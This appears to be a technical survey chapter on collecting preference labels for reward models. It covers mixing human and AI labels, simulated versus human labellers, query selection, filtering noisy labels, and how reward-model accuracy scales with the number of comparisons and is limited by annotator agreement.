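Since AI labels are good on some pairs and bad on others, developers can save human labels for the pairs that need them. Lester James Miranda and colleagues proposed a general method for this in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024). They collected both human and AI labels for about 10,000 pairs, then trained a model to predict how good a reward model would be if the pairs were divided between human and AI labelers in different ways. The mixture predicted to be best produced a better reward model than either kind of label alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

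This approach needs a set of pairs with both kinds of label before it can divide up new ones. Xu and colleagues start with AI labels alone and look for the ones that are probably wrong:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The software ranks the pairs by the reward of the answer that GPT-4o chose minus the reward of the one it rejected.
3. It trusts labels with a large positive difference. When the difference is equally large but negative, the reward model strongly contradicts the label, so the software reverses it.
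4. People label pairs just above that cut-off, where the reward model contradicts GPT-4o less strongly.
5. A new reward model trains on the trusted labels and on several copies of each human label. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat.

Human labels for 6% of Anthropic's conversation dataset raised accuracy on new pairs from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Language models trained on the resulting labels beat their starting versions in 58.1% and 62.3% of contests, respectively, compared with the 55.7% and 60.2% that Xu and colleagues obtained with human labels for every pair.

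Accuracy on the conversations rose by 15 percentage points, although human labels on 6% of the pairs could have directly removed at most 6 points of error. The reward model must have applied the corrections to similar pairs. Choosing which pairs humans labelled also mattered, since the same number of human labels on random pairs raised accuracy by only about 1 point. Copying the human labels and removing doubtful AI labels helped too. In a smaller test on the conversations, five rounds with both steps raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%, but without them it reached only 75.8%.

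The human labels in this experiment must have been unusually consistent. If Anthropic's annotators pick the better answer 76% of the time, no model could predict their individual choices with 90% accuracy. With ordinary, noisy annotators, a label that contradicts GPT-4o would often be the annotator's mistake, and copying it several times would give that mistake more weight.

### Human guidance for 26 million pairs

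*Skywork-Reward-V2* used a small share of human labels at a much larger scale. It collected 40 million pairs from public datasets, most of which language models had written or labelled, and kept 26 million. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, or less than 2% of the final set. The true number may be much lower, since the team collected 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for nine months, which comes to roughly 100,000.

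In the first stage, people check some of the pairs, and a reward model trains on others that language models have labelled. The software tests the reward model on the human-checked pairs, then fetches new pairs similar to them. It fetches eight for each pair the reward model got wrong and fewer for each it got right, depending on the reward model's confidence. Language models label the new pairs, with up to eight similar human-checked examples in the prompt. The cycle runs eight times.

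The second stage, which needs no people, uses the first reward model and a second one trained only on the human-checked pairs to decide which of the remaining labels to keep or reverse. When people inspected samples of these decisions, they agreed with 86% of those to keep a label and 92% of those to reverse one.

The best reward model trained only on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8% on seven tests. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. In an early version of the project, training on 290,000 of the curated pairs was enough to beat the 70-billion-parameter model.

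The table shows how often different ways of labelling reproduced the human-checked labels.

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-checked examples | 93% | 84% |

The comparison favours the last two methods, because the people who made the reference labels had worked with language models. Still, similar examples clearly helped here, whereas the general examples that Lee and colleagues chose by hand often reduced agreement.

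### Do more labels remove the errors?

The main objection to AI labels is that their errors are systematic. If nine people each pick the better answer 76% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right 96% of the time. A language model that overrates confident answers will do so in every pair it judges, and other models may share this bias, so adding more AI labels may not correct it.

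*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) measures how much of the error different judges share. It compares how 32 language models' votes split with how many people's answers split on questions about whether one statement follows from another. As with an ensemble of reward models, averaging reduces only the errors that the judges don't share. A random sample of people has no shared error by this measure, so its error falls towards zero as the sample grows.

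On three sets of questions, all 32 judges together were as accurate as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. The researchers extrapolate that an unlimited number of similar judges would be only as accurate as 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people. This supports the objection, though the questions concern logic and plausibility, not preferences. But most preference datasets contain one human label per pair, and by this measure the panel is better than one person's answer at predicting how people would split.

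Training experiments gave similar results. When Xu and colleagues ran five rounds of their method without human labels, accuracy on Anthropic's conversations rose from 75.0% to 75.7%. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, eight rounds of curation with human guidance raised the reward model's average score from 71 to 79, and to 83 when the researchers also reversed the labels of discarded pairs. Without human guidance, the score reached only about 74. The labelling models dated from 2025 or earlier, and the team could not afford the strongest reasoning models of that time, so current models might do better.

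Defenders of AI labels reply that human labels have biases too, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* also supports this. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also received notes written by language models on what a good answer should contain, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines and language models to check facts and run code.

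A false claim that sounds right will mislead most people who don't look it up, just as it misleads a language model that doesn't check. Adding more annotators would therefore repeat the error, as adding more AI judges does. A majority of several quick judgements could have replaced the checking if the annotators' errors had been purely random.

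## Do savings measured with simulated labellers hold for people?

Most experiments on query efficiency use simulated labellers, which are programs that answer comparisons using a known reward function or a larger reward model. In the best-known direct test, human answers usually ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. Query selection may also save fewer queries with people, because the pairs it picks can be harder to judge.

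Researchers have good reasons to use a program instead of human labellers. Testing five selection rules over ten runs each, with 2,000 comparisons per run, takes 100,000 answers, which would take people about 110 hours at four seconds each. Researchers can also use the known reward function to score the finished policy exactly.

### A labeller with adjustable flaws

The simplest simulated labeller always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark by the PEBBLE team and Anca Dragan, introduced a more realistic one. It handles each pair of clips in four steps:

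1. If neither clip earns a total reward of at least δ_skip, the program skips the pair.
2. If the two totals differ by less than δ_equal, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks a winner at random, with probabilities from the formula below.
4. It reverses that choice with probability ε.

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β Σ γ^(H−t) [r_t(A) − r_t(B)]))

Here r_t is the true reward at step t, and H is the number of steps in a clip. Each of the six standard labellers has at most one flaw.

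| Labeller | Setting |
|---|---|
| Perfect | β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 |
| Noisy | β = 1 |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 |
| Skipping | δ_skip above 0 |
| Tie-giving | δ_equal above 0 |

The noisy labeller errs mainly on pairs of clips with similar rewards. Over a 50-step clip, a reward difference of 0.02 per step adds up to 1, and the labeller picks the better clip 73% of the time. With a difference of 0.1 per step, it picks the better clip 99% of the time. The short-sighted labeller puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten of 50 steps. The thresholds for skips and ties are 10% of the current policy's average reward over the length of a clip, so they rise as the policy improves.

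The mistaken labeller has the same error rate on obvious pairs as on subtle ones, so no selection rule can make its answers worse. The noisy labeller makes more mistakes only when the true rewards are close. Neither reproduces Xing's "hidden" pairs, where one answer is much better but a hurried person misses the reason. The large reward models used in place of people in language-model experiments, including Google DeepMind's in 2026, also don't make mistakes caused by hurried reading.

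### Ties can help more than perfect answers

Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE and Preference PPO on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the perfect labeller, the one that skipped queries and the one that gave ties. They often did badly with the noisy labeller and with the one that made mistakes 10% of the time. Softening the labels by assuming, as Christiano did, that 10% of answers are random barely helped.

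On Quadruped, ties and skips produced better policies than perfect answers did. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern when they ran PEBBLE five times with each labeller.

| Task | Perfect | Tie-giving | Skipping | Short-sighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, score | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 |
| Quadruped, score | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 |
| Hammering with a robot arm, success rate | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% |

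The hammering results varied so much between runs that luck could explain the differences there. Ties could still plausibly help. A perfect labeller picks a winner even when two clips are almost identical, and training then pushes their rewards apart, whereas a tie pulls the rewards together. Allowing a third answer also raises the maximum information a question can convey from 1 bit to 1.58 bits.

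Lee and colleagues also compared selection rules for PEBBLE on Quadruped. The two uncertainty rules, ensemble disagreement and predictive entropy, did best overall. Choosing clips for variety was no better than choosing at random and took longer to compute. With 2,000 queries and a labeller that could give ties, the uncertainty rules led to more ties than the other rules but still trained better policies.

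This result supports the worry that selection favours close pairs, although they did no harm in the simulation. The simulated labeller reports every tie instantly, but a person may need longer to see that two clips are equally good and, if there is no tie button, has to guess.

### What a human answer was worth

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on the same tasks using either human answers or answers from a perfect simulated labeller. On most of the robot tasks, 700 human answers were as effective as 350 to 700 simulated ones.

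On Ant, a four-legged robot, human answers worked significantly better than simulated ones. The instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. In the driving game Enduro, people similarly rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent trained on their answers outperformed one trained on the game's own score. People can therefore sometimes teach an agent better than a simulated labeller that follows the true reward function exactly.

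On most Atari games, human answers did as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human answers did about as well as 3,300 simulated ones, which is 40% fewer. Random mistakes on 8% of pairs could explain this gap, because an answer with that error rate conveys at most 0.6 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for an error-free answer. Christiano and colleagues also suspect that contractors were inconsistent with one another, and that their uneven pace concentrated the labels on a narrow range of behaviour.

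These figures are rough because each human result comes from one run, and one of the researchers answered the questions for two of the eight robot tasks. Every human run used disagreement sampling, so the experiment can't show whether selection saves as many human answers as simulated ones.

### Why a selected question can be harder

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to learn how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Splitting the range in half eliminates as many wrong hypotheses as possible, so a robot using volume removal asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, a difference hardly anyone could detect.

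If people make random mistakes on 5% of randomly chosen pairs, an answer can convey at most 0.71 bits. If a selection rule picks closer pairs and the error rate rises to 20%, the maximum falls to 0.28 bits.

Selection can still be worthwhile, because the answer to a random pair is often predictable. If earlier answers already identify the better clip in a random pair with 95% confidence, a new answer provides only 0.17 bits. The selected pair provides 1.7 times as much information, though it would provide more than four times as much if people made no more mistakes on it than on the random pair. If people also need six seconds for the selected pair and four for the random one, the selected pair provides only 11% more information per second.

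Experiments confirm that people find close pairs harder. In *S-EPOA* (2024), human labels matched the true reward less often as the clips became more similar, and the paper warns that choosing "informative" queries can make this worse. *DAPPER* (2025) gave people a target behaviour, so each pair had a correct answer. People said they could not tell the clips apart in about 60% of the most similar pairs. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time, and they were always right once the difference was large enough. A "can't tell" button therefore lets people avoid many wrong labels, but 100 very similar pairs would yield only about 40 choices.

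Simulations can also miss the burden of repeated questions. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, had 22 people answer questions while a simulated car was driving. With a rule based on the expected value of information, people received 8.2 questions on average and never the same one on consecutive steps. With an uncertainty rule, they received 10.3, of which about 8.5 were such repeats. They also rated the first rule higher for having questions come at important moments (5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.0). Myers and colleagues did not measure how long people took to answer or how often they were wrong.

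Query selection can work with real answers. Melo and colleagues measured their label savings on summaries using choices that people had already made, including mistaken ones. But those savings don't measure how long people took to judge the selected pairs.

### Choosing easier questions

Choosing questions by mutual information favours those that people can answer confidently, because the measure subtracts the answer noise. Bıyık and colleagues compared this method with volume removal, using 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People found the mutual information questions easier on all three tasks. On the simulated tasks, they also reported less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour learned with mutual information.

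In simulations, choosing questions by mutual information also led to slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing them at random. A good selection rule therefore need not produce harder questions, provided its model of human error is right. The standard model predicts mistakes from the reward difference alone, so a question that depends on spotting a subtle factual error would count as easy if the reward difference were large.

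Bıyık and colleagues add an "About Equal" button, with

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B),

where δ is the smallest difference that a person notices. With δ = 1, people press the button 46% of the time when the rewards are equal, and 10% of the time when they differ by 3. The simulated labeller gave fewer wrong answers with this option. The team also subtracts a cost for each question from its information gain and stops asking when even the best question has a negative score. They prove that this is the best time to stop, if the cost and the information are in the same units.

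Other methods select for visible differences directly. *SENIOR* (2025) picks clips with clearly different motion. *CLARIFY* (2025) learns which pairs are ambiguous and avoids them. People who labelled its selected pairs found more of them clear and made fewer mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues found that longer Atari clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context. They suspect that confusing short clips contributed to the failure on Qbert.

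### Telling people what to look for

A robot can also ask why a person prefers one clip. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) followed each comparison of two driving clips with a question about which feature mattered most, such as speed or distance to other cars. In a pilot study, people compared clips more accurately when they were asked these questions, and the estimated β rose from 1.6 to 5.65. With that increase, people who would judge a pair correctly 69% of the time without the questions would judge it correctly 94% of the time with them.

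In the main study by Basu and colleagues, ten people answered 20 questions of each type, and they preferred the car trained with feature questions in 74% of later choices. The study matched the two methods on number of queries, not on human time, so part of that advantage may come from extra work. The feature questions may have made people think harder, but the pairs were also easier, because the software chose clips that differed in only a few features to make the feature question useful.

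Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tell people what to look for before they choose. Their software looks for features that a person neglected when demonstrating a task, such as how close a robot brings a coffee mug to someone. It discards what it had inferred about those features, so selecting pairs by mutual information then favours pairs that differ in them. The researchers also give the person an explanation that says to concentrate on the same features.

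In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each improved the learned reward function, and they worked best together. This approach addresses Xing's point that clever selection does not help if attention stays the same, but the software needs a list of the relevant features and must correctly identify the neglected ones.

### Counting seconds instead of answers

Asking for more information in each answer can greatly reduce the number of questions but save very little time. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long people took to judge whether words were positive or negative. They then used simulated annotators, based on human data, to find how many answers a classifier needed to reach 75% accuracy. Multiplying the time per answer by the number of answers gives the total time.

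| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or most negative of four words, and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs the fewest answers by far, but picking one word takes slightly less time overall. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore choose the question they expect to give the most information per second. This cut learning time by more than 57% compared with active selection of single words to label. Their task is classification, but the same calculation applies to comparisons in preference learning.

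The time per answer depends on the interface. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), showing more options at once made each decision take longer but did not increase the time per option. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), 25 people designing signals for a robot took an average of 27 seconds to answer a query and 9 seconds for each behaviour they chose to try out.

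### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Methods that save labels can be especially sensitive to wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues tested several on six robot tasks, with up to 30% of labels wrong and ten runs per setting. Averaged over the error rates, plain PEBBLE did better on all six tasks than SURF's pseudo-labels or the exploration bonus based on ensemble uncertainty. On Walker, PEBBLE scored 692, SURF 211 and the exploration bonus 584. SURF had improved on PEBBLE when the labels were perfect. Its pseudo-labels probably spread the effect of each wrong answer to other pairs.

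Cheng and colleagues' own method, RIME, looks for labels that contradict the reward model. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so a label with a high loss is suspicious. If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, a reversed label must have a loss of at least

−ln(1 − exp(−ρ)).

For ρ = 0.1, this is 2.35. RIME trains on labels whose losses are below about this value plus a margin. The margin allows for unfamiliar behaviour, which also causes high losses, and it shrinks during training. RIME reverses any label to which the reward model gives a probability below 1 in 1,000, and leaves out the rest. Before the first question, it also trains the reward model to predict the exploration reward, so that the filter doesn't start with a reward model that has random weights.

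With 30% of labels wrong, RIME scored 741 on Walker, compared with 431 for PEBBLE, and its success rate on a button-pressing task was 80%, compared with 22%. But RIME still needed more labels when more of them were wrong. With 500 comparisons on Walker, its score fell from 909 at a 10% error rate to 493 at 30%, and it needed 1,000 comparisons to reach 741 at the 30% rate.

Five students with no knowledge of robotics taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 100 comparisons. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward function written by experts, but RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and did much better than PEBBLE.

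If the students had had a 40% chance of error on every pair, 100 answers would have conveyed at most 2.9 bits, barely enough to tell seven possible behaviours apart. They probably made most of their mistakes on difficult pairs, or had a different idea of a good backflip. A person who is always right on a fifth of the pairs and guesses on the rest also has a 40% error rate, but 100 of their answers can convey up to 20 bits. Simulating a labeller with the same error rate on every pair can therefore underestimate how much information people's answers convey.

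### When people disagree with one another

A label can contradict the majority without being a mistake. Suppose 70% of people always prefer answer A and 30% always prefer B. If one randomly chosen person labels each such pair, 30% of the labels will favour B. Asking five people and taking the majority gives A 84% of the time, but takes five times as many labels.

When people disagree about which of two options is better, whether the pair is worth asking about depends on whose preferences the reward model should represent. If a shared reward model already predicts that 70% of people prefer one option, another answer provides no information, because mutual information treats the disagreement as noise. For a model of one person's preferences, the same answer provides 0.88 bits. Predictive entropy is high for the pair in both cases, so using it to choose questions for a shared reward model could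 waste labels on pairs that divide people.

Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement should eventually avoid this waste, since all members come to predict 70%. But with only a few labels, members trained on different samples of contradictory answers may still disagree, in which case the rule will keep choosing these pairs.

Simulations of varied users are becoming more realistic. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) gives each simulated user a different reward function and applies all five *B-Pref* flaws to every query, whereas Lee and colleagues tested one flaw at a time. In *LEMUR*'s test with such users, choosing queries by entropy gave only a modest gain.

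Filters for wrong labels can make disagreement between people harder to detect. If 95% of people prefer A and the reward model correctly predicts that percentage, each label from the other 5% has a loss of 3.0. With a threshold of 2.35 and without the extra margin, RIME's filter would remove all of these labels from the training data, and the reward model would then become more confident in A.

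## How does reward model accuracy grow with the number of comparisons?

Reward model accuracy grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In published experiments, each doubling of the comparisons added between about one and almost five percentage points. Accuracy here is the share of human comparisons kept out of training in which the reward model gives the higher reward to the answer the person chose. People make mistakes in these test comparisons, so the measured gains are smaller than the real ones.

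### What each doubling adds

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Doubling the model therefore helped as much as collecting 3.1 times as many labels. Each further gain of 1.1 points took twice as many extra labels as the last, rising from 8,000 at the start of the range to 32,000 at the end.

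Anthropic found a similar pattern with chatbot answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) covers seven models, with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and about 140,000 comparisons. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons and with the logarithm of model size. The trends were more regular for helpfulness or harmlessness alone than for the two together.

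For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and added 1.5 million from public datasets. The accuracy of its reward models, which had up to 70 billion parameters, had still not levelled off at the last batch. The final reward model for helpfulness matched 63.2% of the annotators' choices in Meta's own helpfulness test. It matched 80.7% when the annotator had called one answer "significantly better", and 54.7% when the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. The same reward model therefore gets a lower accuracy on a test with more pairs of similar quality.

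The gain also depends on the dataset. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons, using models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The gain per doubling was largest for SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, at 2.4 to 4.7 points. The 7-billion-parameter models gained less per doubling than the smaller ones. (In the WorldPM experiments, the larger model gained more.)

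Shen and colleagues also tested the reward models on RewardBench, whose questions come from outside the training datasets. More data often made no difference there and sometimes worsened the results. SafeRLHF gave the best results on safety questions at every size, and 10,000 of its comparisons did better than 140,000 of Anthropic's.

### A slightly flatter curve

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, cover a wider range of label counts but measure the reward of selected answers instead of accuracy. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a simulated labeller to label 300 comparisons per prompt, and varied the number of prompts to get between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, used each one to select the best of up to 8,192 new answers, and scored the selected answers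 with the labeller.

For M comparisons, the highest average score followed the curve

a + b √(ln M).

The square root of the logarithm is a slightly flatter curve than the logarithm. On it, doubling from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about three quarters as much as doubling from 600 to 1,200. The two curves fitted almost equally well for the smallest model, but for the larger ones the square root of the logarithm fitted significantly better when the labels had no noise. The shape was similar when the labeller's answers were sampled from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of the labels.

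Aouad and colleagues derive the curve from a simple selection problem. If the rewards of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n answers is about σ√(2 ln n) above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't raise the expected reward by more than

σ √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. This argument assumes that a comparison provides no information about answers outside it. In the experiment, however, all the test prompts were new, so every gain came from generalising to answers outside the comparisons. The curve fits the data well, but the theory doesn't explain why it should.

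### The ceiling set by disagreement

If labels match the underlying preference with probability p, the reward model matches it with probability q, and their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

q p + (1 − q)(1 − p).

Suppose that test labels are right 75% of the time. A reward model that is right 90% of the time then agrees with the labels 70% of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). A model that is right 80% of the time scores 65%, and a perfect one scores 75%. Measured gains in accuracy are therefore half the real gains. In general, if labels are right with probability p, measured gains are 2p − 1 times the real gains.

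The independence assumption matters because a reward model can score above 75% by copying the labellers' biases. If labellers prefer long answers for no good reason and the model learns to do the same, it can match their labels more often than it matches the underlying preference.

Researchers usually estimate p from how often two people agree, but the same agreement rate can imply different ceilings on model accuracy. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. If all pairs are equally hard, each expert is right 83% of the time, and a perfect model would match that share of individual labels. If the experts instead always agree on 43% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, a perfect model would match only 71.4% of the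 labels. The ceiling can't be lower than the agreement rate if the labellers come from the same group.

| What people compared | Who agreed | Agreement rate | Ceiling on matching one person's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts (Stiennon and colleagues) | Researchers with each other | 73% | 73–84% |
| Research reports | Experts with each other | 71% | 71–83% |
| Chatbot answers (Anthropic) | Researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 63–76% |

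The upper figures assume that all pairs are equally hard and that both people are equally accurate. The second assumption is doubtful for Anthropic's 63%, which is the agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers, although Banerjee and colleagues cite it as agreement among annotators. If the researchers were right 85% of the time, the crowdworkers would be right only about 69% of the time.

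The research-report project treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound and concludes that its model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. This conclusion holds only if nearly all the disagreement comes from pairs where experts choose at random. If the experts' mistakes are instead spread evenly over all pairs, a perfect model would match the majority of three experts 92% of the time, which leaves much more room for improvement.

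A reward model can also be more accurate than the people who labeled its training data, because their individual mistakes partly cancel out. Anthropic's largest reward model learned from crowdworkers' choices, yet it agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

Some disagreement remains even when one person judges the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called one slightly better.

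Better instructions for annotators can raise the accuracy ceiling. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), three annotators judged whether each answer was correct, and clearer instructions increased the share of unanimous judgements from 61% to 75%. If their mistakes were independent, each annotator's error rate fell from about 15% to 9%.

Agreement also rises when the pairs are easier. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calculates that annotators pick the better of two randomly chosen answers 73% of the time when β²σ² is 2 and 84% of the time when it is 10, where β is the annotators' sensitivity to differences in quality and σ is the spread of quality among the answers. A dataset with high agreement may therefore have better annotators or more obvious differences between answers. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), for instance, reports around 80% agreement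 on legal answers, but for pairs that had already passed verification.

### Fewer but better labels

A reward model trained on a small dataset can be more accurate than one trained on a much larger dataset. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on several datasets and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. Training on the paper's own 10,681 pairs gave a score of 88.8%, compared with 79.1% for Open Assistant, an earlier public dataset, and 73.9% for Anthropic's conversations, which contain about 166,000 comparisons.

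The amount of human work fell much less than the number of pairs. At least three annotators rated each pair, and the researchers and their data vendor discarded about half of all ratings. If they kept three ratings per pair, the project required roughly 64,000 judgements, each scoring both answers on five qualities. Newer models also wrote most of the answers, and the reward model learned from scores instead of choices, so better labels can't explain the whole improvement.

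Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on different parts of the dataset and tested in two ways whether it could identify the better answer.

| Training data | Pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| General, science and code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
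| General only | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Code only | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Languages other than English only | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| Science only | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |

Reward models trained on the 4,918 science pairs did as well as those trained on the whole dataset, and models trained on the non-English pairs did better on both tests. Answer length is part of the reason. With the English data, accuracy on short correct answers fell from 84.6% to 59.8% when the wrong answer was long instead of short. With the non-English data, it fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. These results show that the mix of data matters more here than its size, but not that a random eighth of the same data would have been enough.

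### Should developers filter out bad labels?

Both HelpSteer projects filtered their labels heavily. For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. They report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But removing outliers would raise this figure even if the annotators were no more accurate.

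Other evidence supports filtering. In an early version of *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs barely improved the reward model, while curated pairs kept improving it. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) mixed human choices from the Arena website with choices flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. The flagged choices harmed the reward model, especially when there were few human choices.

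Shen and colleagues provide the main evidence that filtering is unnecessary. When they reversed 30% of the training labels, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy. These percentages overstate the models' robustness, because guessing gives 50% accuracy. A reward model that falls from 70% to 55% keeps 79% of its accuracy but only about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

A stronger argument against filtering is that it throws away whatever useful information the discarded pairs contain. Driss and colleagues keep every pair but give it a weight. They compute how a small change in each weight would affect the trained reward model's loss on a trusted set of comparisons, then raise the weights of helpful pairs and lower those of harmful ones. To target science, mathematics and coding, they started from 155,577 Arena comparisons and trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters.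 Weighting reduced the loss on new questions by 15%, to 0.578, while the best filtering method reached 0.619.

This method had access to 6,796 trusted pairs from the target subjects, which could have been used as training data instead, so the researchers compared ways of dividing a fixed number of trusted pairs. For every total they tried, using 250 pairs to set the weights and training on the rest gave a lower loss than training on all of them. Adding 110,000 AI labels from Gemini to 45,000 human ones improved results when the pairs had learned weights, but not when every pair counted equally.

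### One label per pair or several?

With a fixed number of answers, a developer can ask about many pairs once or about fewer pairs several times. Suppose each answer is right 75% of the time and errors are independent. Each answer carries up to 0.19 bits of information, so three answers about different pairs carry up to 0.57 bits, while three about the same pair carry only 0.45. Taking the majority of those three gives the right answer 84% of the time but keeps only 0.37 bits.

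Labelling new pairs is therefore better as long as they are cheap to make. If one label costs 1 unit and making a pair costs c units, three pairs with one label each cost 3 + 3c, while one pair with three labels costs 3 + c. Repeated labelling gives more information per dollar once c exceeds about 0.46. A language model can write two responses for far less than it costs to have a person compare them, so labelling each pair once is usually better. Repeated labels make more sense if an expert has to write each prompt or a real robot has to perform each clip.

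Research on ordinary classification reaches a similar conclusion. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) finds that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer repeatedly when examples are cheap and annotators' accuracy is above a threshold. *ActiveLab* (2023) finds that relabelling appears vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong, a common error rate for preferences. The results are compatible because *ActiveLab*'s software relabels only some examples, choosing between a new example and another label for an old one based on which should help more.

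*Clean or Annotate* (2021) also chooses which labels to check, relabeling the examples most likely to be wrong. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that choosing this way reduces errors more than rechecking at random. The HelpSteer2 team asked two more annotators only when the first three strongly disagreed, which kept the average at 3.41 annotators. With preferences, though, disagreement often means that two answers are almost equally good, and more labels on such a pair are of little use.

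Several labels per pair also show how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* used agreement among annotators to estimate this strength and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair had four annotations, so the saving would not justify paying for the extra ones. The method is useful mainly when a dataset already has several annotations per pair.

Repeated labels also bring a test's scores closer to a reward model's real accuracy. If each label is right 75% of the time, the majority of five labels is right 90% of the time, so the test measures about 79% of a real gain in accuracy, compared with half for single labels. However, labeling five times as many pairs once each is still a better way to tell which of two reward models is more accurate, because the larger sample more than makes up for the noisier labels.

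### What one accuracy figure hides

Average accuracy can hide large differences between subjects. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs with a clear human winner. One picked the winner in 88% of mathematics pairs and 74% of coding pairs, and the other in 71% and 57%. A large general dataset also does not necessarily cover a specialised subject. The unweighted model that Driss and colleagues trained on all 155,577 Arena comparisons had a loss of 0.663 on science, mathematics and coding, only slightly below the 0.693 that comes from giving every pair even odds.

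A reward model's accuracy can also fall after it is trained, as the policy improves and its answers change. Meta's researchers warn that this can happen quickly, so they collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers before each round of training. Anthropic's reward models were less accurate when both answers had high rewards. Good answers are harder to tell apart and were rarer in the training data. In each of the reward model's three most confident mistakes in another test, one answer admitted ignorance and the other was polished but misleading.

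Two reward models with equal accuracy can also differ in calibration, which is how closely their predicted probabilities match the frequencies of people's choices. If a well-calibrated model gives one answer in each of many pairs a 0.8 probability of being preferred, people choose that answer in about 80% of those pairs. Calibration matters because policy training uses the size of the reward difference as well as its sign, and because pseudo-labelling and active selection rely on predicted probabilities.

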